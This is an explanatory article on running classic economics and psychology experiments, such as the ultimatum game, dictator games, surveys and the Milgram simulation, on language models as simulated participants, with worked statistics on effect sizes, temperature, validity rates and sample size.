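# Language Models as Participants in Classic Behavioural Experiments

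## Experiments, participants and language models

Since 2022, researchers have been running well-known experiments from economics and psychology on language models, which are programs that take a piece of text and continue it one word at a time. The researchers write the experiment out as text, let the model continue it, and compare its answers with those of the original participants. Behavioural economists and psychologists have decades of results on how people split money, how they judge probabilities, and how far they will go in obeying orders. Some researchers want to learn how the models behave, while others want to know whether a model could stand in for human participants in at least part of the work.

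The ultimatum game is a convenient example because it is short. The experimenter gives one person, the proposer, a sum of money, and the proposer offers a share of it to a second person, the responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. In *Association Between Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) of the Serotonin Transporter Gene and Behavioral Response*, 441 adults played for 1,500 yen, which the proposer could divide in steps of 10%. Everyone played the proposer first, then played the responder with a different partner and stated whether they would accept each possible offer.

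*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) reports the results of several meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). The average offer is 41.5% of the money, the average responder will accept as little as 27.1%, and responders reject about 16% of offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept anything above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer the minimum.

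The same game can be given to a language model as a prompt, which is the text the model continues. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) wrote a prompt that explains the rules and then describes a proposal that Ms. Huang has to accept or reject, in which Mr. Wagner has $10, takes $6 for himself and offers her $4. The prompt ends with "Answer: Ms. Huang decides to", and the model supplies the next word. Only "accept" or "reject" counts. The researchers varied the names and amounts, using eleven possible offers and 10,000 pairs of names, for a total of 110,000 prompts.

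Ms. Huang is a simulated participant, meaning one run, or one prompt variant, of a language model treated as a person in an experiment. No money changes hands, and Mr. Wagner is not a real person who can be punished. Even so, the most capable of the five models tested, all from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, accepted offers in the ultimatum game at rates close to human ones, though its training text almost certainly included descriptions of the game.

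### Conditions, effect sizes and replication

Judging whether a model's answers are close to human ones requires a measure. A condition is one version of an experiment, differing from the others in the factor under test. For example, offers of $1 and $4 are two conditions of the ultimatum game. In the yen sessions, each person took part in every condition. Researchers often assign people to conditions at random instead, so that they can attribute a difference in answers to the factor they changed rather than to which people were in each group.

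An effect size measures how much the conditions differ. The commonest one, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two average answers divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of answers within the groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If people rate the fairness of an offer from 1 to 10, and the average is 6 in one condition and 5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, then d = 0.5 and the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes these labels as arbitrary, and a treatment that reliably lowered the suicide rate would be very important even with a d of 0.1.

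The effect size d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers, which causes trouble when the participants are runs of a model. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) tested a model of the GPT-3.5 generation on the "less is better" effect, in which people judge a gift that is expensive for its kind more generous than a pricier gift that is cheap for its kind. The original study found d = 0.69, a large replication with human participants found 0.78, and the model's answers produced 9.25. Two averages can be nine standard deviations apart on a rating scale only if the answers within each condition hardly vary. The model's result should therefore not be read as an effect twelve times as strong, since it probably reflects this lack of variation at least as much as a strong reaction to the gifts.

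Replication means testing the same question on new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes it from reproduction, which means rerunning the same analysis on the same data. Findings about people often fail to replicate. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on the correlation scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

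So the human benchmark is uncertain. When a model fails to show a published effect, people might fail to show it too, so Park and colleagues compare their results with both the original study and the later repeat with human participants. They also call their own runs replications, which is a slightly loose use of the word, since running a model adds no new data about people.

### How a model picks a word

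A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

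A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over k of exp(z_k / T)

If a model gives "accept" a score of 2 and "reject" a score of 1, the probability of "accept" at T = 1 is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. At T = 0.2, dividing by the temperature turns the scores into 10 and 5, and the probability of "accept" rises to over 99%. At T = 2 it is about 62%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top option approaches 100%, and as T grows without limit, all options become equally likely. Changing the temperature never makes a lower-scored option more likely than a higher-scored one.

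The early studies used different temperatures. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, set the temperature to 0 so that each prompt had one fixed answer. Argyle and colleagues used 0.7 when they generated text. Aher and colleagues and Park and colleagues used 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Repeated runs of a prompt at temperature 0 have a standard deviation of zero, so Cohen's d is undefined.

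Runs at temperature 1 do differ, but not in the way people do. Repeated runs of one prompt are independent draws from a single distribution, whereas people each bring their own history, and someone who turns down 30% of the money will normally turn down 20% as well. Independent draws lack this consistency unless something in the prompt, such as a name, supplies it. More randomness does not seem to make the runs vary as people do. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models in 45 configurations on a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none, alone or pooled, showed the full range of variation among people.

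The stage of training a model has reached also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a survey question, it may well continue with another one, because questionnaires list one question after another. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and answer helpfully and truthfully. In the most common form, people rate the model's answers, the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. The original GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model. The model that Park and colleagues tested had been through post-training, as have most models that the public uses.

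A post-trained model sticks to the answer format far more reliably, which helps a simulation. But people are often unhelpful and wrong, and training a model out of those habits may remove the behaviour that an experimenter hopes to see. Aher and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, noting that if developers produced a model with no gender differences in its output, nobody could use it to simulate the gender differences that psychologists have measured.

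### Two reasons to run the experiment

Binz and Schulz wanted to understand GPT-3, an opaque program, so they applied the tools psychologists have long used to study the human mind, which is also opaque, from the outside. They asked whether GPT-3 could solve the tasks and how its behaviour compared with people's.

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed using language models as an indirect way to study humans. Economists already reason about a simplified human, *homo economicus*, by giving him preferences and information and working out what he would do in a given situation. Horton suggested using a language model the same way and called it *homo silicus*. In a footnote, he described experiments that study the models for their own sake as fascinating but distinct from his proposal. He expected researchers to try ideas on a model first, for a few dollars,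 and then confirm them with real participants.

The two aims can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. If a model solves a puzzle that most people get wrong, Binz and Schulz can record a success, while for Horton's purpose the model has failed to behave like a person. Learning about people from a model is also much harder than studying the model itself, because it requires a further argument that the model matches people in cases nobody has checked. Horton returned to this point in a 2026 revision written with Filippas and Manning. They ask whether a prompt that brings a model closer to human data, such as an instruction to care only about efficiency, shows that people really think that way. They conclude that this inference is too strong for now, because nobody can yet say why a given prompt helps.

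Five papers in nine months set the pattern for later work:

- In June 2022, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes (short written scenarios followed by a question) and a set of longer tasks from cognitive psychology.
- In August 2022, Aher and colleagues simulated groups of named participants in the ultimatum game and in studies of sentence reading, risk and obedience.
- In September 2022, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer survey questions as thousands of real respondents, described by their demographics.
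- In January 2023, Horton ran GPT-3 through three classic studies from behavioural economics and a hiring scenario based on his own field experiment.
- In February 2023, Park and colleagues put fourteen psychology studies to GPT-3.5, with about a thousand runs for each.

### Surveys and experiments

Unlike the other papers in this list, *Out of One, Many* by Argyle and colleagues compares GPT-3 with surveys rather than experiments. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each description, called a persona, told the model whom to answer as by giving details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability of each candidate's name. They called the result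 a silicon sample.

The procedure has a statistical purpose. The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so GPT-3 without a persona reflects a skewed mixture. If V is the vote and B the description, the overall vote is

P(V) = sum over B of P(V given B) × P(B)

Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from the nationally representative survey and only P(V given B) from the model. This corrects the mixture of people, but not any errors the model makes about how a particular kind of person votes.

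GPT-3's Republican share of the two-party vote was close to that of the survey's respondents. It was 39.1% against 40.4% in 2012, 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. The model's vote matched the individual respondent's in 85% to 89% of cases. The 2020 result is the most interesting because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election.

Some of this is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions included party and ideology, and it is easy to guess how a strong Democrat voted. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but 59%, 62% and 53% for pure independents, which is little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. That is fair, but it also means the model did best where a simple rule would have done well.

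Reproducing an experiment may be even harder than reproducing a survey. A survey measures a level, such as the share of older churchgoers who vote Republican, and ordinary text contains many clues about who believes what. An experiment measures how answers change when one detail of the situation changes and the people stay the same. Text probably contains less information about that, and many classic experiments became classics because their results surprised people. It is also difficult to change just one thing in a prompt, because a model may fill in whatever the text leaves out, and fill it in differently in each condition. Horton and his co-authors discuss this objection in their 2026 revision and reply that human participants probably do the same.

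Horton points out, however, that social scientists often care more about the direction of an effect than about exact levels. If a model leans the same way in both conditions, the lean cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other, so the difference can be right even though both levels are wrong. This requires the error to be the same in both conditions. In the election data, GPT-3's error varied, with its Republican share 1.3 points too low in 2012, 4.5 too low in 2016 and 6 too high in 2020. Elections are not conditions of one experiment, so this is only a hint that the error would differ between conditions. But a six-point shift in a two-way choice amounts to a d of about 0.12. That is as large as the entire effect that human participants showed, in the replications Park and colleagues drew on, when they read a passage calling people "consumers" instead of "individuals" and then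 said how far they trusted others to save water.

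## How an experiment is turned into prompts and scored answers

Some experiments cannot be presented as text, so the first step is to choose one that can. Park and colleagues chose from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published psychology studies with thousands of new participants. They left out 14 of the 28 before collecting data, because these relied on pictures, changes of font or handwriting, comparisons between countries, or something else that a text-only model could not receive.

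Converting a study into text can also change it. Psycholinguists use garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but lead readers to misread them at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. The human data that Aher and colleagues used for comparison show how often readers continued to misunderstand such sentences. Their prompt only has the model complete the statement "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was" with either "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". They acknowledge that this simplifies the human task. As a result, the human and model results are not quite measures of the same thing.

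### Writing the prompt

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a typical prompt as having three parts: a description of the person or group to simulate, a stimulus such as a vignette, and the questions. Not every study uses all three. In one study by Park and colleagues, the choice is between kissing a favourite film star and receiving $50, and the prompt describes no person. Most of its text is there to make the answer easy to score. It opens with instructions to replace "[blank]" with a single capital letter, then gives the question with options A and B, and closes with a checklist that repeats the formatting instructions.

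Binz and Schulz scored each vignette answer on whether it was correct and on whether a person might have given it, meaning that it was either correct or a common human mistake. Some vignettes offered only the correct answer and the one people usually pick, so any choice would have counted as human-like. The researchers therefore added a third option that was neither. In the Linda problem, which asks whether a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist, the third option was that she belonged to the NRA, the American gun owners' association. The test is still lenient, since a random guess among the three options would count as human-like two times out of three.

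### The Turing Experiment

Aher and colleagues formally defined the procedure and called it a Turing Experiment. It is a computer program that simulates a whole sample of participants in a particular study, whereas in Alan Turing's test a machine has to pass as one person. Researchers can use the simulation to see which human behaviours a model reproduces and which it distorts.

The program takes as input participant details, such as names, occupations or ages, and experimental conditions, such as the sentence to judge or the sum on offer. In the ultimatum game, the inputs are the two players' names and the offer. The output is a record, a text transcript of one simulated run that contains the outcome. The ultimatum game's record is just the prompt plus "accept" or "reject", while the record of a longer experiment grows as the experiment goes on.

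The definition also requires the simulation to be zero-shot, meaning that neither the program nor the model's training data should contain earlier data from the experiment, because the model might repeat them. Researchers can easily meet this requirement in the prompt. A prompt that tests whether a model can recognise garden-path sentences would normally include a few solved examples, but the prompt about Ms. Olson includes none. Researchers cannot enforce the requirement for training data when another company has trained the model on an enormous body of text. Aher and colleagues admit this, and they wrote new material for three of their four studies.

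### Two kinds of query

The program can query the model in two ways. A k-choice query suits questions with a fixed list of k answers. Call the prompt s and the allowed answers c_1 to c_k, and let p(s c_i) be the probability that the model continues s with c_i. The simulated share of answer i is

p_i = p(s c_i) / Z, where Z = p(s c_1) + ... + p(s c_k)

Z is the validity rate, the probability that the model's continuation is one of the allowed answers. Dividing by Z makes the shares add up to 1.

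Suppose the model continues the prompt about Ms. Huang with "accept" with probability 0.12, with "reject" with probability 0.36, and with anything else, such as "think it over", with probability 0.52. Then Z = 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48, and the simulated acceptance rate is 0.12 / 0.48 = 25%. This figure is unreliable because more than half of the probability went to answers that the calculation ignores. If all of those were acceptances in other words, the rate would be 64%, and if all were refusals, it would be 12%. If Z were 0.99, the 25% would be off by less than a percentage point. With Z at 0.48, the prompt needs rewriting.

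To raise Z, the total probability the model gives to the allowed answers, Aher and colleagues put those answers in the first lines of the prompt and cut phrases that the model tended to repeat in unwanted answers. For example, the ultimatum prompt begins with the statement that Ms. Huang had to decide whether to accept or reject the proposal. With the most capable model, Z reached 99.5% for the ultimatum game and 95.5% for the sentence judgements.

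They did this before looking at any outcomes. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers a great deal, so a researcher who checked the acceptance rate after every rewrite could stop, perhaps unintentionally, at the wording that happened to match the human result. This is similar to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of human data until one gives the result they hoped for. Using Z, the researcher can decide when to stop rewriting without considering whether the model accepts or rejects.

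This rule is sensible but incomplete. Several wordings may all have a Z near 1 and still produce different acceptance rates, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. A high Z also doesn't show that the answers are realistic. Some smaller GPT-3 models gave valid answers to the ultimatum prompt more than 93% of the time, yet accepted at much the same rate whatever the offer.

The other kind of query is a free response, in which the model writes its own continuation. Researchers need it when the answer is a number or an action. In one of the four studies, simulated participants estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult human. The validity rate in pilot runs was low because the models wrote whole sentences. Aher and colleagues fixed this by changing the prompt to specify an integer and end with an open square bracket. They accepted only digits followed by a closing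 bracket.

Free text about actions is harder to score. In the simulation of Milgram's obedience experiment, where an experimenter orders the participant to give another person electric shocks, the model writes a sentence about what the participant does next. The program then puts that sentence into a second prompt, a k-choice query with the answers "shock" and "not shock". The same model writes the behaviour and classifies it, and a classification mistake would look like a decision by the participant.

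### Collecting and discarding answers

Most researchers send their prompts through an API, which lets a program query the model directly. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends this over a chat website, where researchers usually cannot fix the model version or the temperature, and where a memory feature could carry material from one run into the next. A less obvious problem is that some research software stores replies and returns the stored one when it receives an identical prompt, so a thousand runs of the same prompt would produce a thousand copies of one reply.

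Park and colleagues sent each run as a new call, put the replies in a table, and removed every entry that was not an allowed answer, such as "?" or "/". Removing invalid runs approximates dividing by Z. In the example above, 1,000 runs would leave about 480 valid answers, of which about 120 would be acceptances, again 25%. Both methods carry the same risk. If a model gives invalid answers more often in one condition than in another, the researcher is comparing samples that were filtered differently, as when more people drop out of one arm of a medical trial.

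The last step is to analyse the answers as the original researchers did. Park and colleagues preregistered an analysis plan based on the one for Many Labs 2. The plan worked for eight of their 14 studies. In the other six, nearly every run produced the same answer to a central question, so the answers varied too little for the planned analysis.

### Making participants differ

Unlike a human sample, a simulated one varies only where the researcher builds in variation, and the early studies did this in different ways.

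Aher and colleagues created 1,000 participants by combining "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames from US census data. They chose 100 common surnames for each of five racial groups, picking ones whose bearers nearly all reported belonging to that group. For the ultimatum game, they paired each surname with five others, one from each group, and used all four combinations of titles, giving 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 pairs. The sample is balanced but not representative, since a fifth of the participants have Native American surnames, far above that group's share of the US population.

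The researchers tested whether swapping "Huang" for "Wagner" has a consistent effect or only adds noise. If the model treats each pair of names as particular people, a pair with a high acceptance rate for an offer of $2 should also have a high one for $3. With the most capable model, acceptance rates correlated above 0.9 across offers of $1 to $4 and across offers of $6 to $9. Names therefore supply some of the consistency that separate draws from one prompt lack. But this consistency comes from whatever the model associates with a surname or title, which may well be a stereotype.

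Horton used personas, which he compares to the cards that economists hand out in laboratory markets. A card might tell a participant that producing a widget costs 15 tokens. Some of his simulated participants were told "You only care about fairness between players", and others were given socialist, moderate or libertarian personas. A persona produces larger and more predictable differences than a surname, but it comes close to dictating the answer. When a model told to care only about fairness picks the equal split, this mainly shows that it follows instructions. Lin makes a similar point about prompts that ask how a highly conscientious person would organise their week.

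Personas can also describe a population. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a table in which each row gave one person's age, ethnicity and gender, in the proportions that Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, uses for representative UK samples. A program inserted each row into a prompt, added the questionnaire, and sent it to GPT-4o mini as a separate request. Using these proportions at least makes clear whom the sample is supposed to represent.

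Park and colleagues kept the prompt identical within each condition, so all the variation among their 1,000 or so runs at temperature 1 came from random word choice. A follow-up tested whether the lack of demographic descriptions explained the uniform answers by adding random ones to one study, a moral dilemma about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others. All 982 runs still judged the act impermissible.

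Binz and Schulz ran the model at temperature 0, so they had in effect a single participant. With one fixed answer per vignette, they could not tell whether the model had nearly chosen another. When they tested for biases in choices between gambles, they instead read off the model's probability of choosing each option at temperature 1, which is in effect a k-choice query. Even at temperature 0, a model may still answer differently from one run to the next. Lin lists small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, changes to the provider's equipment, and unannounced model updates as causes.

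### What the sample size counts

Horton's first draft raised the objection that there is only one model, so the sample size might seem to be one however many answers the researcher collects. He replied that prompts can make one model act as many different agents. This is true, but the sample size then depends on the number of different prompts, not the number of answers.

Suppose that a prompt has a 25% probability of producing "accept". The standard error of the acceptance rate after n runs, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

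√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.25, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.43 points after 10,000. The estimate approaches 25%, a property of that one prompt that a single k-choice query would have given. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* compares a language model to a machine that makes a new die for each prompt and rolls it to pick the next word. Rolling one die 10,000 times gives a precise estimate of its probabilities but no information about the other dice.

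Now suppose that equally reasonable prompts, with other names or other wordings, have acceptance rates that vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With m prompts and n runs of each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m × n))

where σ_b is the spread between prompts and σ_w² is the variance of single runs, about 0.19 here. If a researcher spends 10,000 runs on one prompt, the first term stays at its full size and the standard error is 10 points. If the same 10,000 runs cover 100 prompts, the standard error is about 1.1 points. A new human participant always contributes to both terms, because each one is a different person.

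*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives a simple example of the mistake, in which a researcher collects 1,000 completions at temperature 1, analyses them as 1,000 independent participants, and reports confidence intervals that are much too narrow. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. The 10,000 pairs of names in the ultimatum game show how GPT-3's responses vary across those names, but the sample still includes only one wording and one model.

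The 2026 revision that Horton wrote with Filippas and Manning treats each model as the unit of analysis. The researchers put 24 versions of a hiring decision to 43 models, five times each, for about 5,160 answers. When they estimated the effect of a minimum wage, they clustered the standard errors by model to allow for similarity among answers from the same model. The uncertainty therefore reflects 43 models rather than thousands of independent employers. Models are not people, and many of them learned from similar text, so even 43 may overstate the number of independent participants.

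Researchers also have to decide how many runs to collect, and they have gone about it in several ways:

- *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) covers four studies that had 8,558 human participants between them. The researchers took the smallest condition in any of the four, which had 44 people, as the minimum for every study and scaled the other conditions in proportion. This gave 3,574 answers. It preserves the shape of the original designs, but the number 44 comes from a study of people, and there is no particular reason why it should suit a model.
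- For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers took existing data on 60 simulated participants per model and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them at random, to see how the standard error shrank as the number of participants or trials grew. The existing data came from an earlier wording of the prompts, and the researchers did not test whether the same pattern held for the corrected wording.
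- Lin suggests setting the precision first, for example by running the questionnaire until the 95% confidence interval for the average is within 0.2 of a point on a five-point scale.

The last two methods show when to stop running a given set of prompts. They do not show whether the set is wide enough.

### Repeated trials and repeated conditions

In many experiments, people make a series of choices and learn from the results. If a model has no memory between calls, each prompt has to include the earlier choices and their results. Binz and Schulz wrote programs that added each of GPT-3's choices, and the feedback it received, to the prompt before asking for the next choice.

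In the horizon task, for example, people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. The experimenter fixes the first four choices to control how much the person knows about each option, and the person then makes either one or six free choices. In the text version, the prompt contains the payoffs so far and GPT-3 picks option F or option J. The program adds the choice and its payoff to the prompt and sends it back to the model. Another task, with spaceships and planets, ran for 20 rounds in each of 200 simulations. Here the sample size is the number of simulated histories. Two simulations that start from the same instructions can receive different payoffs and go on to make different choices, so there is more reason to count them as separate observations than two draws from a fixed prompt.

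Carrying the history as text can affect a model's answers. GPT-3 strongly favoured whichever option it had seen more often in the fixed choices, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz think this comes partly from its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. Lin notes that when a model answers several questions in one text, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, so later answers tend to agree with the first. Consistent answers may therefore show only that the model writes coherent text.

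A model's lack of memory between calls is an advantage in a within-subject design, in which every participant goes through every condition. People who meet the same question twice may guess what the experimenter is looking for or adjust their answers to be consistent. Horton avoided this in a test of status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is described as the current arrangement. He gave 100 simulated participants randomly chosen beliefs about the relative importance of car safety and highway safety. Each one divided a budget five times, once with neutral wording and once with each of the four possible splits presented as the status quo. Each of the 500 answers came from a separate call, so none could influence another.

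Only the sentence about beliefs stayed the same across the five conditions, because the model filled in everything else about the person anew in each call. Participants who drew the same belief had identical prompts, so there were only as many distinct participants as distinct beliefs, which could be well below 100.

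## Economic games, fairness judgements and hiring choices

A simulated responder in the ultimatum game should at least react to the size of the offer. Aher and colleagues tested five GPT-3 models with offers from $0 to $10 out of $10, and four failed this test. The two smallest models accepted almost every offer, while the mid-sized one rejected almost every offer, including the full $10. The second largest accepted $0 about 60% of the time and $10 every time, but otherwise its answers depended little on the amount.

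Only the largest model, text-davinci-002, matched the human pattern, almost always accepting offers of $5 or more and rarely accepting $0 or $1. The smaller models' training text probably described the game too, so such descriptions were not enough to produce the pattern. They may still have been necessary, and the ultimatum game is the only one of the four studies for which Aher and colleagues wrote no new version.

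The human benchmark is also coarse, because the researchers took it from two book chapters that summarise the literature. The comparison is therefore most reliable for extreme offers, where nearly everyone agrees. Offers of $2 to $4 are a harder test because people disagree about them, and the simulation's oddest result was in this range.

### The gender gap at $2

The largest model accepted a $2 offer 60% of the time on average when a woman made it to a man, and 20% of the time when a man made it to a woman. Acceptance rates were similar for pairs of men and pairs of women. Aher and colleagues connect the gap to the "chivalry hypothesis", which predicts that men are more accepting when they play with a woman, and note that human studies of gender do not all agree.

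The human studies disagree quite badly. *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* (Eckel and Grossman, 2001) found that people were more likely to accept a given offer if it came from a woman, which fits the simulation. But it also found that women accepted more often than men, and that two women almost never failed to agree. In the simulation, men accept more often. If x is the acceptance rate in same-title pairs, simulated men accept (60 + x)/2 percent of $2 offers on average and simulated women (20 + x)/2 percent, a gap of 20 points whatever x is.

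Solnick (2001), in *Gender Differences in the Ultimatum Game*, found that both men and women demanded more from a female proposer, the opposite of chivalry. Li, Qin and Houser (2018), in *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining*, repeated Solnick's experiment at a large US university and a large Chinese one and found little evidence of gender differences at either. The human data therefore do not support a 40-point gap, and they leave unclear which direction a smaller gap would go.

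My best guess at the cause is a stereotype attached to "Mr." and "Ms." in ordinary text, though nobody has shown this. The difference between the two groups of pairs is statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but with thousands of name pairs this only means that titles reliably change the model's output.

### A price rise after a snowstorm

Horton ran the experiments in his January 2023 draft on GPT-3, mainly a later version called text-davinci-003, for about $50 in total. In the February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning move those results to an appendix, call the old models "woefully out-of-date", and repeat the experiments on newer ones. They disclose that Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, whose Claude models are among those tested, and that all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for the experiments and the documentation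 for the software that runs them.

One of the experiments comes from a 1986 study by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. They described a hardware store that sells snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm, and asked people whether this was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. About 82% called it unfair or very unfair.

Horton gave GPT-3 the same scenario, but added a political persona and varied the size and wording of the price rise. Simulated participants on the right were more tolerant than those on the left. Larger rises drew more disapproval, and even the libertarians objected to the largest. The wording had little effect.

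For the revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning used GPT-4 with six personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and four new prices: $16, $20, $40 and $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. In about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical. The authors then scored the answers from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair) and fitted a regression, which for a moderate gives

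rating = 2.86 − 0.006 × (price rise in dollars)

A socialist persona lowers the rating by 1.44 points and a libertarian one raises it by 0.86. This left-to-right ordering largely survived rewording of the scenario, even adversarial rewording, and was weaker in translation. The political label alone explains 80% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 4% for the size of the price rise alone. Increasing the rise from $1 to $85 lowers the rating by only half a point, and the fitted rating for a libertarian at a price of $100 is still about 3.2, which is better than "acceptable". The limit on the price rises that Horton's GPT-3 libertarians would accept therefore seems to have mostly disappeared with GPT-4.

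The simulation doesn't really predict the 82% figure, because the share of simulated participants who object depends on the mix of political views they are assigned. All the left-leaning participants called the $20 price unfair or very unfair. The fitted rating for a moderate is 2.83, much closer to "acceptable" than to "unfair", and conservatives and libertarians rate it higher still. For 82% of a simulated sample to object, roughly four in five would have to be on the left. The original participants came from Toronto and Vancouver, and the paper suggests, as speculation, that an urban Canadian sample may have leaned left. Without information about those participants' politics, almost any human percentage would be compatible with some mixture of personas.

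The political gradient is more useful as a hypothesis. The 1986 study did not report it, and a researcher could test it on people cheaply. It may well be right, but answers this uniform look more like a summary of what each political label stands for than the opinions of 100 different socialists.

### Six dictator games

In a dictator game, one player chooses how to divide money and the other has no say. Charness and Rabin ran a set of these games in 2002 in which Person B chose between two fixed allocations, called Left and Right. B had to weigh their own payoff against the total payoff or against equality.

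Horton described the games to GPT-3 and asked it to choose, first with no persona and then with an instruction to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. Without a persona, text-davinci-003 chose the allocation with the larger total. With a persona, it made the choice that matched the instruction. The smaller GPT-3 models typically made the same choice regardless of the instruction.

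The revision covers four newer models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each played each game 100 times at temperature 1. Without a persona, Llama was more selfish, and the other three leaned towards the larger combined payoff. None matched human choices, even though the original paper is almost certainly in the training data of all four. With personas, the models followed the instructions nearly perfectly. The main exception was the Berk23 game, where pure fairness requires player B to leave both players with nothing, and neither DeepSeek nor Llama did so.

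The table gives the payoffs as (A, B), the share of people who chose Left, and the choice each persona implies. The last column is the share choosing Left in a weighted mixture of the three personas.

| Game | Left | Right | People choosing Left | Efficient | Inequity-averse | Self-interested | GPT-4o mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 52% | Right | Left | Left | 63% |
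| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 67% | Right | Right | Left | 53% |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 27% | Right | Right | Left | 53% |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 100% | Left | Right | Left | 90% |
| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 78% | Either | Right | Left | 53% |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 31% | Right | Left | Either | 10% |

### Mixing personas to match people

Models without a persona were poor predictors of people, and models with one were predictable but extreme. Horton and his co-authors therefore looked for a blend. For each persona they recorded the share of runs that chose Left in each of the six games, which gives a list of six numbers v. They then chose the weights w that minimise

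‖w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S − v_people‖²

where E, I and S stand for efficient, inequity-averse and self-interested. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For GPT-4o the best weights were 0.37, 0.10 and 0.53.

In Barc2, the efficient persona chooses Right, giving up 25 so that the other player gains 350, and the other two personas choose Left. The mixture therefore predicts that 10% + 53% = 63% choose Left, compared with the 52% of people who did. The other predictions in the table are calculated the same way. Two of the games contain a tie. In Berk26, both options have the same total, and GPT-4o's efficient persona always chose the equal split. In Berk29, the self-interested persona gets 400 either way, and the table assumes that it chooses Right.

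Recomputing the weights tests the assumption and helps explain an oddity in the revision, which lists the human target for Berk29 as 0.68. That is the share of people who chose Right, while 31% chose Left. If self-interested participants choose Right and the target is 31%, the best weights are 0.37, 0.10 and 0.54, almost exactly the published ones. With a target of 68%, they would be about 0.27, 0.23 and 0.50. The 0.68 is therefore probably a misprint that did not affect the calculation.

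Even on the games used to fit it, the mixture's predictions are off by 18 percentage points on average. Better weights would not help much. For example, only the self-interested persona chooses Left in Barc8 and Berk15, so any mixture of the three personas predicts the same share for both games, but 67% of people chose Left in one and 27% in the other.

Charness and Rabin's own model can handle this difference. It gives Person B the utility

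U_B = (ρr + σs) × π_A + (1 − ρr − σs) × π_B

where π_A and π_B are the payoffs, r is 1 if B has at least as much as A, and s is 1 if B has at most as much. The number ρ is the weight B puts on A's money when B is ahead, and σ is the weight when B is behind. In Berk15, moving to (600, 600) is worthwhile if ρ is above 0.2. In Barc8, moving to (700, 500) leaves B behind, and if σ is zero it is worthwhile only when ρ is above one third. Someone with ρ = 0.25 gives up 100 in Berk15 and keeps it in Barc8. Plenty of real people seem to be like this, and none of the three personas is.

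The weight on inequity aversion was small, and zero for three of the four models, but this hardly shows that people don't care about fairness. The persona cares only about fairness, to the point of preferring (0, 0) to (800, 200) in Berk23, a choice no human participant made.

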